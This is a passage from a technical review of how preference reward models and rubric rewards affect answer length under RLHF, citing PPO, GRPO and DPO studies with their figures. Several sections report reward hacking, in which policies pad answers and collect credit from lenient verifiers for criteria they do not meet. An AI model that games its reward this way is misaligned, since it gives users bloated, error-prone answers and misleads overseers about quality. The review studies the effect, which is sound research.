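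Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used more recent data and a stronger starting model, training reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. Including the prompt, the chosen texts averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on this data still tended to give longer answers higher scores on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.53.

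That is surprising if length bias comes only from longer answers winning more often. But a few very long rejected answers could raise the average even if the longer answer usually wins. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between the benchmark's prompts.

They then ran PPO for one pass through 20,000 prompts. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, answers averaged 679 tokens after training with their corrected reward model and 722 with another length-corrected model. They compare these with an "original baseline" of 754 tokens but do not specify whether this is the model before PPO or a policy trained with an uncorrected reward. If it is the model before PPO, both runs shortened its answers. If it is the policy trained with an uncorrected reward, the corrections shortened answers by 4% to 10%, but the figures do not show whether PPO had lengthened them. In either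 case, the choice of reward model measurably affected length under PPO.

Other recent studies leave the size of the effect uncertain. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained policies with PPO, but the ordinary reward model in its main comparison included a length penalty, so it does not show how much answers would grow without one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, avoided PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings, which is probably one reason recent PPO measurements are scarce. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's answers on ArenaHard doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, but it trained the model with GRPO rather than PPO.

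Zhao and colleagues measured how reward changed with length in their models. It rose steadily among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases fell slightly at the greatest lengths. Where reward follows this pattern, PPO should lengthen a policy's short answers at first and then slow down. A policy that already writes long answers would gain little reward from writing more. This could also help explain why length increases differ so much between studies, since Singhal's WebGPT policy started at 100 tokens and Li's policies wrote answers of around 700 tokens.

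PPO with the newest reward models might even shorten some answers. Four of the five models tested by Fein and colleagues were less likely to choose a correct mathematical answer after it had been padded. The tilting formula predicts that a policy trained against such a model would write shorter mathematical solutions, if the model penalizes length in the policy's own answers as it did in the padded ones. Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their results do not show how much shorter the solutions would be.

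## When rubric rewards also make answers longer

Answers can still grow longer when the reward comes from a written rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies on rubric rewards, and the answers became 1.6 to 4.1 times as long. They used GRPO, so PPO might have produced different lengths from the same rewards. Their results point to two separate causes: verifiers that credit criteria an answer doesn't meet, and rubrics that give little weight to leaving things out.

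### Four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers but did not supply rewards for training.

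| Subject and verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate | Growth in length | Change in overall rating (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1× | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 2.8× | −0.95 |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4× | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend | 1.6× | −0.31 |

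The paper does not name the run behind the most quoted figure, a rise in answer length from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. This 2.8-fold increase matches only the medical run with the strong verifier. A second figure, a rise from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, comes from HealthBench prompts. The HealthBench scores listed with these lengths rise from 0.21 to 0.31, which also matches the strong-verifier run, since the weak-verifier run ended at 0.28. Both figures therefore seem to describe the same policy answering different prompts.

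In the weak-verifier medical run, a 4.1-fold increase would bring answers to about 8,500 characters. That is close to the most that fits in 2,000 tokens, so the 2,000-token limit may have stopped answers from getting longer.

GRPO's length normalization may cause some of the growth in answer length in every run, but it cannot explain the difference between the weak and strong verifiers, because the training settings were the same. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may account for part of that difference.

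### Credit for criteria that answers do not meet

The exploitation rate in the table measures how much of a policy's new credit is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. The rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. Near the end of the weak-verifier medical run, the rate was about two thirds. It rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small policies.

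In 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits classified, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35% it inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related concept or a mention of the general topic. Loosely related remarks can therefore earn credit, which may be why the weak verifier led to longer answers. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, though the mix of causes was nearly identical.

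*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this weakness by editing 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. The verifier GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the two verifiers kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, so answers with the required content seldom needed the generic statements to earn credit.

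These exploitation rates depend on the panel being right. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts passes and fails equally. The strong verifier scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76 and 75. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than the strong verifier, and some of the "wrong" credits may reflect the panel's stricter reading of the rubric. Even unanimous judges may be wrong, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made language-model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

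HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, provides a partial check. The weak-verifier run's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell slightly to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-verifier run reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show that training had gone on too long.

### Criteria that reward coverage

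Answers also grew 2.8-fold with the strong verifier, which made far fewer errors. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for another cause by classifying the 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for 500 prompts. None of the criteria in their training data had a negative weight. The few that required something to be absent were phrased as requirements to meet, such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

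| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Correlation with length | Correlation with number of claims | Correlation with number of incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

They propose that training on such rubrics teaches a policy to cover as much as it can. It is easy to list facts that an answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it could be bloated, misleading or subtly wrong. An extra fact or disclaimer may therefore earn credit, while the rubric often doesn't penalize the harm this does to the rest of the answer.

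Another of their measurements supports this explanation. The starting model earned 75% of the available reward when it could see the medical rubric and 25% when it could not. It could already write most of what the rubrics required, so much of the possible gain lay in guessing which items would count. During training, the share of safety disclaimers it supplied rose from 26% to 60%, the largest increase of any category. A sentence advising the user to see a doctor suits many medical questions, so it is an obvious item to add.

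Longer answers also contained more errors. The share of wrong claims had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria an answer met, but answers that met more criteria made more claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and an answer with 40 has four. The longer answer also has more correct information, but the reader has to separate it from more mistakes.

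The correlations track each prompt across eight saved versions of the policy, after subtracting that prompt's average. This removes differences between prompts, but not the effect of training time. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so each would correlate with anything else that rose. Absence scores barely changed and rest on few criteria, so they were less likely to correlate with anything. The contrast between 0.53 and roughly zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established causation and suggest testing for it by changing the weights or adding negative criteria.

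*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides part of the missing evidence by measuring how edits to answers change the reward. The researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for to an untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four domains. Under the usual weighted sum, the reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the medical reward by only about one point. The answers with added material also scored 25 to 38 points worse on a separate rating of redundancy.

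In medicine, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Here the extra text itself caused the higher reward, but the experiment does not separate verifier error from the rubric's design, because either could give credit for material that nobody requested.

### Opposite verdicts from the same judges

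Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel judges compare the starting model's answers with those of the policy trained in the strong-verifier medical run. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it.

The ratings given without the rubric suggest why. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 on a seven-point scale, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80. Factual correctness, relevance and the overall rating each fell by about a point. Since 90% of the rubric's weight was on presence criteria, judges who followed it mostly rewarded completeness, the one quality that had improved. A weak verifier cannot explain this result, because the same strong models made both comparisons.

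The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate five named qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall rating. They also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the starting model. No human readers took part in the comparison.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the same policy's answers had grown less. The trained policy beat the starting model under the rubric but lost to it under the rubric-free judges on 33% of the prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, compared with 70% for the original prompts. The overall rating fell by only 0.24.

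In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In writing, both chose the trained model almost every time. In science they disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Training on a rubric reward can therefore improve answers in one subject and make them worse in another, as judged without a rubric.

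### Stronger verifiers and stricter judges

The most obvious remedy is a better verifier. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, replacing the weak verifier with the strong one removed about 40% of the added length in medicine and nearly 60% in science, though medical answers still almost tripled in length.

*Judging the Judges* found a different pattern with one of the same verifiers. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical rubrics, without a KL penalty, and had the judge give one score for the whole rubric. They then measured answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters.

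| Judge used in training | Mean characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier in the earlier runs, led to the longest answers here. The paper's text gives a lower average for GPT-4o-mini, 2,930 characters, but this doesn't change which verifier led to the longest answers. Nearly all the answers from the GPT-OSS-120B run reached the limit, so their full length is unknown. The cut-off also hurt them. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208 on this test, below the starting model's 0.266, but scored 0.322 on a larger set of HealthBench prompts with room for 8,192 tokens.

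The two studies differ in too many ways to identify one reason for the contrast. One possible reason is that a strict judge has two opposing effects on length. It gives no credit for vague padding, which should shorten answers, but it also requires the policy to state every element explicitly, which takes more words.

Differences in strictness account for much of the disagreement between judges. Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 answers that both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had rated during training. The ratings differed substantially for about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. In one case, the rubric required an answer to name both the hormone motilin and the pattern of gut contractions it controls, but the answer named only motilin. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.0 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 2.6, so adding a sentence about the contractions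 could have raised the score much more under DeepSeek.

Much of the extra length had no measurable benefit. When Liu and colleagues trained with the GPT-4o-mini judge but updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA), answers averaged 1,629 characters instead of 3,869, and the HealthBench score was almost the same (0.295 instead of 0.296). The judge and rubrics had not changed, so the reward alone does not determine answer length.

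The researchers also combined two judges' ratings, giving more weight to the more confident judge, and filtered out answers on which the judges differed widely. The best policy trained this way scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best policy trained with a single judge. The pair of judges that led to the shortest answers included Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which also led to the shortest answers when used alone. This suggests that the choice of judges affected length more than the filtering did.

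### Criteria against padding

Another remedy is to add absence criteria or give them more weight. In the 13-point egg rubric, the short answer scores higher than the padded one once "no irrelevant material" is worth more than 3 points. However, none of these experiments measures how adding a conciseness criterion to an otherwise unchanged rubric affects length.

The closest test is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Its method, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions and adds a failure clause to each, such as delaying urgent care. A dimension earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids the failure. Other material in that dimension can't make up for the failure, as it could if the only penalty were a small deduction.

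After training with this method, the model's medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and roughly 12,000 with the ordinary weighted sum. The method therefore reduced the growth, but answers still more than tripled in length. Adding material can still earn credit in another dimension. The failure clauses themselves made only a small difference to appropriateness, which was 36.8 with them and 34.5 without.

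Shorter answers were not necessarily better, either. A policy can learn to write less and still omit the most important recommendation. Halving the response limit under the weighted sum made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness hardly changed, at 27.1 compared with 26.0.

Fan and Yoon use conciseness to scale the whole reward instead of giving it a fixed number of points. A judge rates relevance, coherence and conciseness from 0 to 1, and they multiply the rubric reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest rating. If the padded egg answer had a Q of 0.5, its reward would fall from 0.85 to 0.64, below the short answer's 0.77. Their full method improved medical benchmark scores, but they report no answer lengths and did not test this factor separately.

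### Criteria added during training

A fixed rubric cannot cover every habit that a policy develops. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that addresses this by adding criteria during training. For each prompt, it pairs answers from the current policy with answers from either the starting model or the previous version of the policy. A language model looks for differences that the rubric misses, including signs that an answer exploits the rubric, and turns them into new criteria. After removing duplicates, OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to the rubric before the next update.

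Some of the new criteria discourage padding, such as one requiring that an answer "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", but others reward more content. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the new criteria were worth about 40 points, only 3 of them for being concise and focused. The rest included points for reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative method, cost analysis and advice on scaling up. Adding criteria during training can therefore reproduce the original imbalance.

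Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and reported win rates on AlpacaEval, but no answer lengths.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
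| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

With human-written rubrics alone, the ordinary win rate rose by 16 points while the length-controlled rate did not improve, as would happen if the whole gain came from longer answers. OnlineRubrics raised the length-controlled rate by 2 to 4 points over those rubrics, so its answers were probably better at equal length. But the gap between the two win rates also widened, from 18 points to 23 and 25. A wider gap is a sign of longer answers, so these results are not evidence that OnlineRubrics reduced length.

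Two later methods that change rubrics during training still rely on a separate length penalty. *EvoRubric* (2026) can add criteria with negative weights but also penalizes overlong outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that without such a penalty, responses kept growing until training became unstable, even though the rubric changed during training. Under ordinary GRPO, without the rubric reward, responses shrank to almost nothing.

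## Direct comparisons of the two reward types

The closest published comparisons of preference and rubric rewards all change something else along with the reward type, so none of them isolates its effect on length. A clean test would train the same starting policy twice with PPO, using the same prompts and settings, once with a preference reward model and once with a rubric reward. Both rewards would draw on judgments from the same people. The researchers would then compare the lengths of the answers and ask readers whether any extra text was useful.

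Claims about rubrics go further than this evidence supports. *CDRRM* argues that optimizing an opaque reward function makes a model prone to reward hacking. *Rubrics as Rewards* lists response length among the superficial features that preference reward models tend to overfit, but its experiments compared different ways of using a judge model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found longer answers under rubric rewards but had no preference-trained policy for comparison. Two older studies, both using PPO, come closer to a direct comparison.

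### Separate error rewards against one preference reward

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) started with T5-large, a small model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. One group of annotators gave two kinds of feedback on its answers. For the preference reward, they compared pairs drawn from four answers to the same question. For the separate rewards, they marked each error in a single answer and named its type. Each job took about six minutes per question.

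The marked errors became the training data for three reward models:

- **Relevance:** each clause earns +1, or −1 if the model detects irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.
- **Factuality:** each sentence earns +1, or −1 if the model detects a false or unverifiable statement.
- **Completeness:** the whole answer gets one score for how little information it leaves out.

PPO then used a weighted sum of the three rewards, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The criteria have names, but trained networks score them, and the completeness model was trained on pairs with the same loss as a Bradley-Terry model, so this isn't quite a rubric in the current sense. The experiment compares rewards for named types of error with a reward for unexplained overall preference.

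On 200 test questions, annotators found more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in the preference-trained policy's answers than in the starting model's, but far fewer factual errors. The policy trained on separate rewards made fewer errors of both kinds than the preference-trained policy. In direct comparisons, its answers were more complete 19.5% of the time, less complete 9.5% of the time, and tied otherwise. Annotators preferred its answers overall on 61 questions and the preference-trained policy's on 49, a difference that could be due to chance.

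Wu and colleagues give no average length for the preference-trained policy, so the study does not show which reward produced longer answers. With the separate rewards, average length on the development set rose only from 96.7 to 101.8. (The paper does not state the unit, which is probably tokens.)

The extra irrelevant and repetitive text under the preference reward is a sign of verbosity, because padding consists largely of such text. In one published example, asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the starting model answered in 27 words, the policy trained on separate rewards in 57, and the preference-trained policy in 71. The longest answer added a sentence about when one of the two men who held the office that year had led the Conservative Party. But in another example, about a cut of beef, the preference-trained policy gave the same answer as the starting model.

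### How the weights changed length

The study's best evidence about length comes from runs that changed only the relevance weight. The table shows their results on the test set. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of clauses or sentences in which the reward models detected no error.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
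| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

A little arithmetic shows why the weight matters so much. Take a sentence that is true but irrelevant and has two clauses. It earns 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight twice. With a weight of 0.4, adding the sentence lowers the reward by 0.3. With 0.3 it lowers the reward by 0.1, and with 0.2 it raises the reward by 0.1. (This leaves out the completeness score and the KL penalty.)

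The sum also has no upper limit, unlike the normalized rubric rewards described earlier. A policy can therefore keep earning points by writing more true sentences, if the relevance model accepts them.

Removing one reward at a time had even larger effects on length. Without the relevance reward, average length on the development set rose from 101.8 to 179.3. The policy copied long stretches of the passages and, in one answer, gave the cost of a shipwreck twice. Length fell to 78.1 without the factuality reward and to 93.9 without the completeness reward. A reward with named criteria can therefore make the same policy brief or wordy, depending on which criteria it includes and how they are weighted.

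### Other differences between the two rewards

The preference reward gave PPO one score at the end of each answer, while the relevance and factuality rewards arrived after each clause or sentence. Another experiment in the same study suggests that this timing matters. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue prompts without toxic language. Scoring only the finished text reduced the average toxicity of the worst of four continuations from 0.192 to 0.130, while scoring after each sentence with the same toxicity detector reduced it to 0.081. Some of the advantage on the factual questions may therefore come from earlier and more precise feedback rather than from naming the criteria.

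The preference reward model was also weak. It predicted only 57.2% of human choices, while the completeness model predicted 70.9% of human comparisons of completeness. Wu and colleagues suggest that comparing two long answers overall is more ambiguous and subjective than judging one type of error. That is plausible, but both models learned from fewer than 3,000 annotated questions. A better preference reward model might have led to fewer irrelevant clauses.

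### Formulas against learned reward models

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, do report lengths for both kinds of policy. They replaced the reward model with a formula that anyone can read:

$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{words}}{100}\times\text{variety}\times\text{relevance to the question} & \text{open-ended question}\\[6pt]\text{variety}\times\text{similarity to a reference answer} & \text{closed-ended question}\end{cases}$$

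Variety is the share of the answer's three-word sequences that are distinct, so repetition lowers it. A text-retrieval model measures relevance and similarity, and the similarity score is rescaled to match the range of the length term. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types beforehand.

If GPT-4 classifies the egg question as open-ended, the length term for the 37-word answer B is about six times that for the 6-word answer A. The formula has no length term for questions GPT-4 classifies as closed-ended. The criteria are explicit, but for open-ended questions they include length, which an ordinary rubric would not reward directly.

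Kim and Seo fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conversations collected by Anthropic, then ran PPO for up to 5,000 steps against the formula, simpler versions of it, and four learned reward models. GPT-4 judged the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts for win rate and for how many sentences were relevant to the question.

| Reward used in PPO | Average tokens | Win rate | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 126 | 15.9% | 85.9% |
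| SteamSHP-XL | 154 | 19.6% | 80.2% |
| OpenAssistant | 186 | 19.1% | 85.0% |
| UltraRM-13B | 213 | 28.0% | 83.1% |
| StarlingRM-34B | 220 | 29.1% | 85.3% |
| Length only | 351 | 16.9% | 76.5% |
| Length × variety | 285 | 20.3% | 81.6% |
| Length × variety × relevance | 305 | 23.2% | 84.8% |
| Full formula | 243 | 23.4% | 85.1% |

The full formula lengthened answers by 93%, compared with 22% to 75% for the four learned reward models. The policy trained with it also won less often than the policies trained with the two strongest reward models. Kim and Seo say the full formula improves the win rate without unnecessary verbosity. That is fair relative to the simpler formulas, whose policies wrote 285 to 351 tokens, but not relative to the learned reward models.

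The share of relevant sentences barely fell under the full formula, so most of the added sentences were on topic. This measure misses some padding, though, because an on-topic sentence can still be unnecessary.

The length-only result looks very different from that of Singhal and colleagues, whose length-only reward did about as well as a reward model. Kim and Seo attribute the difference to the length of training. Their length-only reward raised the StarlingRM-34B score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and lowered it afterwards, and Singhal's runs stopped well before that point. Singhal's formula also had a target length, while Kim and Seo's reward keeps increasing with length.

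### Short tasks as a test of padding

Kim and Seo repeated the experiment with prompts from AlpacaFarm and tested the policies on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks. The SuperNI score, ROUGE-L, measures overlap with a reference answer. Many tasks have short reference answers, so unneeded words usually lower the score.

| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | SuperNI score |
|---|---|---|
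| None (starting model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0% | 17.3 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Full formula | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Full formula, random question types | 34.8% | 28.4 |

StarlingRM-34B led to the highest win rate but halved the SuperNI score. The full formula raised the win rate less and left the SuperNI score unchanged. It lost that advantage when Kim and Seo assigned the question types at random. This suggests that rewarding length only for questions that need long answers matters more than whether the reward is a formula or a network. Longer answers probably contributed to the low SuperNI scores, but Kim and Seo do not report answer lengths for these runs, and the policies may also have become worse at the tasks.

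For closed-ended questions, the formula compared answers with a reference, which the reward models did not have. The formula also depended on learned preferences, because Kim and Seo added terms until its reward rose together with StarlingRM-34B's score during training. The two policies' similar lengths, 243 and 220 tokens, are therefore partly a result of the formula's design.

### Matched ratings and preferences

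The HelpSteer2-Preference data contain both attribute ratings and preferences for the same answers, so they come closest to basing both reward types on the same human judgments. A developer could build one reward model from the ratings and another from the preferences, then train a policy with each.

For the policy result they highlight, Wang and colleagues instead used a reward model that combines both kinds of training. They trained the policy with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, and it scored 85.0 on ArenaHard. The combination therefore works well, but one policy is not enough to determine whether the ratings or the preferences affected its length. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also presents the two approaches as complementary.

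### Rubrics and checklists with DPO

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived a general five-dimension rubric from 70 preference pairs. A judge model used the rubric to pick the better answer in pairs of answers to real user prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these choices with DPO, so the policy never received rubric scores.

They compare this policy with others from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a checklist supplied the preferences for one policy and reward models supplied them for others. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary win rate, the style-adjusted win rate, and the change. Arena-Hard adjusts for formatting and length, while AlpacaEval adjusts only for length.

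| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 → 42.8 (−8.5) | 33.5 → 36.2 (+2.7) |
| UltraFeedback labels | 52.8 → 47.9 (−4.9) | 33.7 → 38.7 (+5.0) |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.8 → 46.4 (−4.4) | 37.6 → 38.1 (+0.5) |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 → 50.3 (−4.8) | 44.8 → 41.5 (−3.3) |
| Checklist | 54.6 → 48.4 (−6.2) | 36.2 → 37.1 (+0.9) |
| Derived rubric | 54.2 → 57.0 (+2.8) | 42.8 → 42.2 (−0.6) |

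Xie and colleagues take the 4.8-point drop for Skywork, compared with the 2.8-point gain for their rubric, as a sign that the Skywork policy relied on verbosity. The other rows make that hard to accept. The starting model dropped by 8.5 points before any of this training, so style helped the Skywork policy less than it had helped the starting model. The checklist policy also dropped by more than either policy trained with a reward model, even though its criteria were explicit.

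The results on AlpacaEval differ again. Its length adjustment raised the starting model's win rate by 2.7 points but lowered the derived-rubric policy's by 0.6, which suggests that training with the rubric made answers somewhat longer. The win rate of the policy trained on UltraFeedback labels, which GPT-4 produced by rating four qualities, rose the most after the adjustment.

The derived rubric can push response length in either direction, because one dimension rewards concise wording without filler and another rewards comprehensive and sufficiently detailed coverage. Xie and colleagues attribute the Arena-Hard result to the rubric's emphasis on clarity and conciseness, but they did not test a rubric without that emphasis.

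They also evaluated their own policy but copied the other rows from the checklist study, so differences in evaluation could explain some of the contrast. They don't report answer lengths for any of these policies.

The policy trained with Skywork, the strongest reward model, scored higher than the checklist-trained policy on all four measures from these two benchmarks. The advantage claimed in the checklist study's title must therefore come from other tests.

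### Comparing answers with the criteria in view

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares "implicit" and "explicit" rewards. As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an implicit reward is a judge's single overall score, and an explicit reward is a weighted average of the judge's scores on each criterion. Both methods use written criteria, so neither can substitute for a preference reward model.

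One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports after searching the web. When the judge that supplied the training rewards also graded the reports, explicit scoring led 42.8 to 38.6. When a different judge graded the same policies, implicit scoring led 30.5 to 24.2. On a set of medical questions, the two were within 0.2 points of each other. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that implicit scoring, which gives a single overall score, worked best, but these results suggest that the ranking can depend on the judge used for evaluation.

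Another of their runs shows that pairwise comparison can use stated criteria. The judge saw the rubric and compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The policy trained this way scored 46.3 with the training judge and 35.5 with the other judge, ahead of both methods that scored answers one at a time. Policies trained with knockout tournaments among the answers, also judged with the rubric, scored between 38.6 and 43.1 with the other judge.

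Testing a Bradley-Terry model against an ordinary rubric changes both whether the criteria are written down and whether the feedback comes from comparing answers or scoring each one alone. An advantage for either reward could come from the second difference. Yang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 18,000 tokens, so lengths could have differed widely, but they report only quality scores.

### The comparisons side by side

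| Study | Task and data | Optimizer | Judge of quality | Length result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Factual questions with passages; feedback from one group of annotators | PPO | People and trained reward models | Separate rewards: 96.7 to 101.8; none given for the preference reward | Timing of the reward; accuracy of the reward models |
| Kim and Seo | Anthropic conversations | PPO | GPT-4 | From 126 tokens to 154–220 with reward models and 243 with the full formula | Formula rewards length and uses reference answers |
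| Wang and colleagues | Ratings and preferences for the same answers | REINFORCE | ArenaHard | No comparison by reward type | One reward model combines both |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | User prompts; checklist or reward model picks the better answer | DPO | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | Adjusted win rates only | ArmoRM also scores named attributes |
| Xie and colleagues | User prompts; judge with a derived rubric picks the better answer | DPO | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | Adjusted win rates only | Separate evaluation of the rubric policy |
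| Yang and colleagues | Research reports with written rubrics | GRPO | Training judge and a second judge | None given | No preference reward model |

Only Kim and Seo measured length under PPO for both a learned preference reward and a reward with stated criteria. The learned rewards led to shorter outputs, but the stated criteria included a bonus for every word.

### Accuracy on reward benchmarks

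Many claims that rubrics outperform reward models concern how often each picks the better of several existing answers. On RewardBench 2, Xie and colleagues' rubric raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B as a judge from 74.4% to 80.9%. A Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.2%. But with a general judging prompt written by experts, Qwen3-8B scored 78.9%, so it could beat that reward model without the derived rubric. Another Skywork reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 86.5%.

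These figures are weak evidence of how long a trained policy's answers will be, because a judge could choose correctly in most benchmark pairs and still reward the kind of padding that the policy learns in training.

In Kim and Seo's results, the more accurate reward did not always produce the better policy. Their full formula chose the better answer in 59.5% of cases on the original RewardBench, against 70.6% for UltraRM-13B. Yet the formula's policy had the higher win rate in the AlpacaFarm experiment, 37.2% to 34.1%. In the experiment with Anthropic's conversations, UltraRM-13B's policy won more often, 28.0% to 23.4%.

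The length-only reward, used as a judge, picked the better answer in 77.7% of the benchmark's ordinary chat comparisons but only 32.0% of the difficult ones. A reward model that relies on length can therefore look accurate on easy comparisons but do worse than chance on hard ones.

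## Removing length bias from either reward

If a preference reward model can learn from pairs without learning to prefer longer answers, length bias is not inherent in pairwise training. Singhal and colleagues' balanced Stack data suggested this is possible, since PPO against the resulting reward model made answers shorter. Some later corrections change how the reward model learns, so they bear directly on whether pairwise training must produce the bias. Others leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its output, or the resulting update, according to the answer's length, and developers can use these with a rubric too.

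### A fixed charge per token

The simplest correction subtracts a constant α for every token in the answer:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,L(y)$$

With a penalty of α per token, the tilting formula gives an increase in the ideal policy's mean length of (a − α)s²/β instead of as²/β. In the worked example, the reward rose by 0.00405 per token and answers grew by 101 tokens. A penalty of 0.001 per token would reduce that growth to 76 tokens, 0.00405 would eliminate it, and 0.006 would make answers 49 tokens shorter than before training.

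At 0.00405 per token, the length penalty lowers the reward by about 1.2 for every 300 tokens, whether they are filler or necessary explanation. It therefore does the most harm on questions that need long answers. If the rubric reward ranges from 0 to 1, an explanation of that length could not offset the loss even by meeting every criterion.

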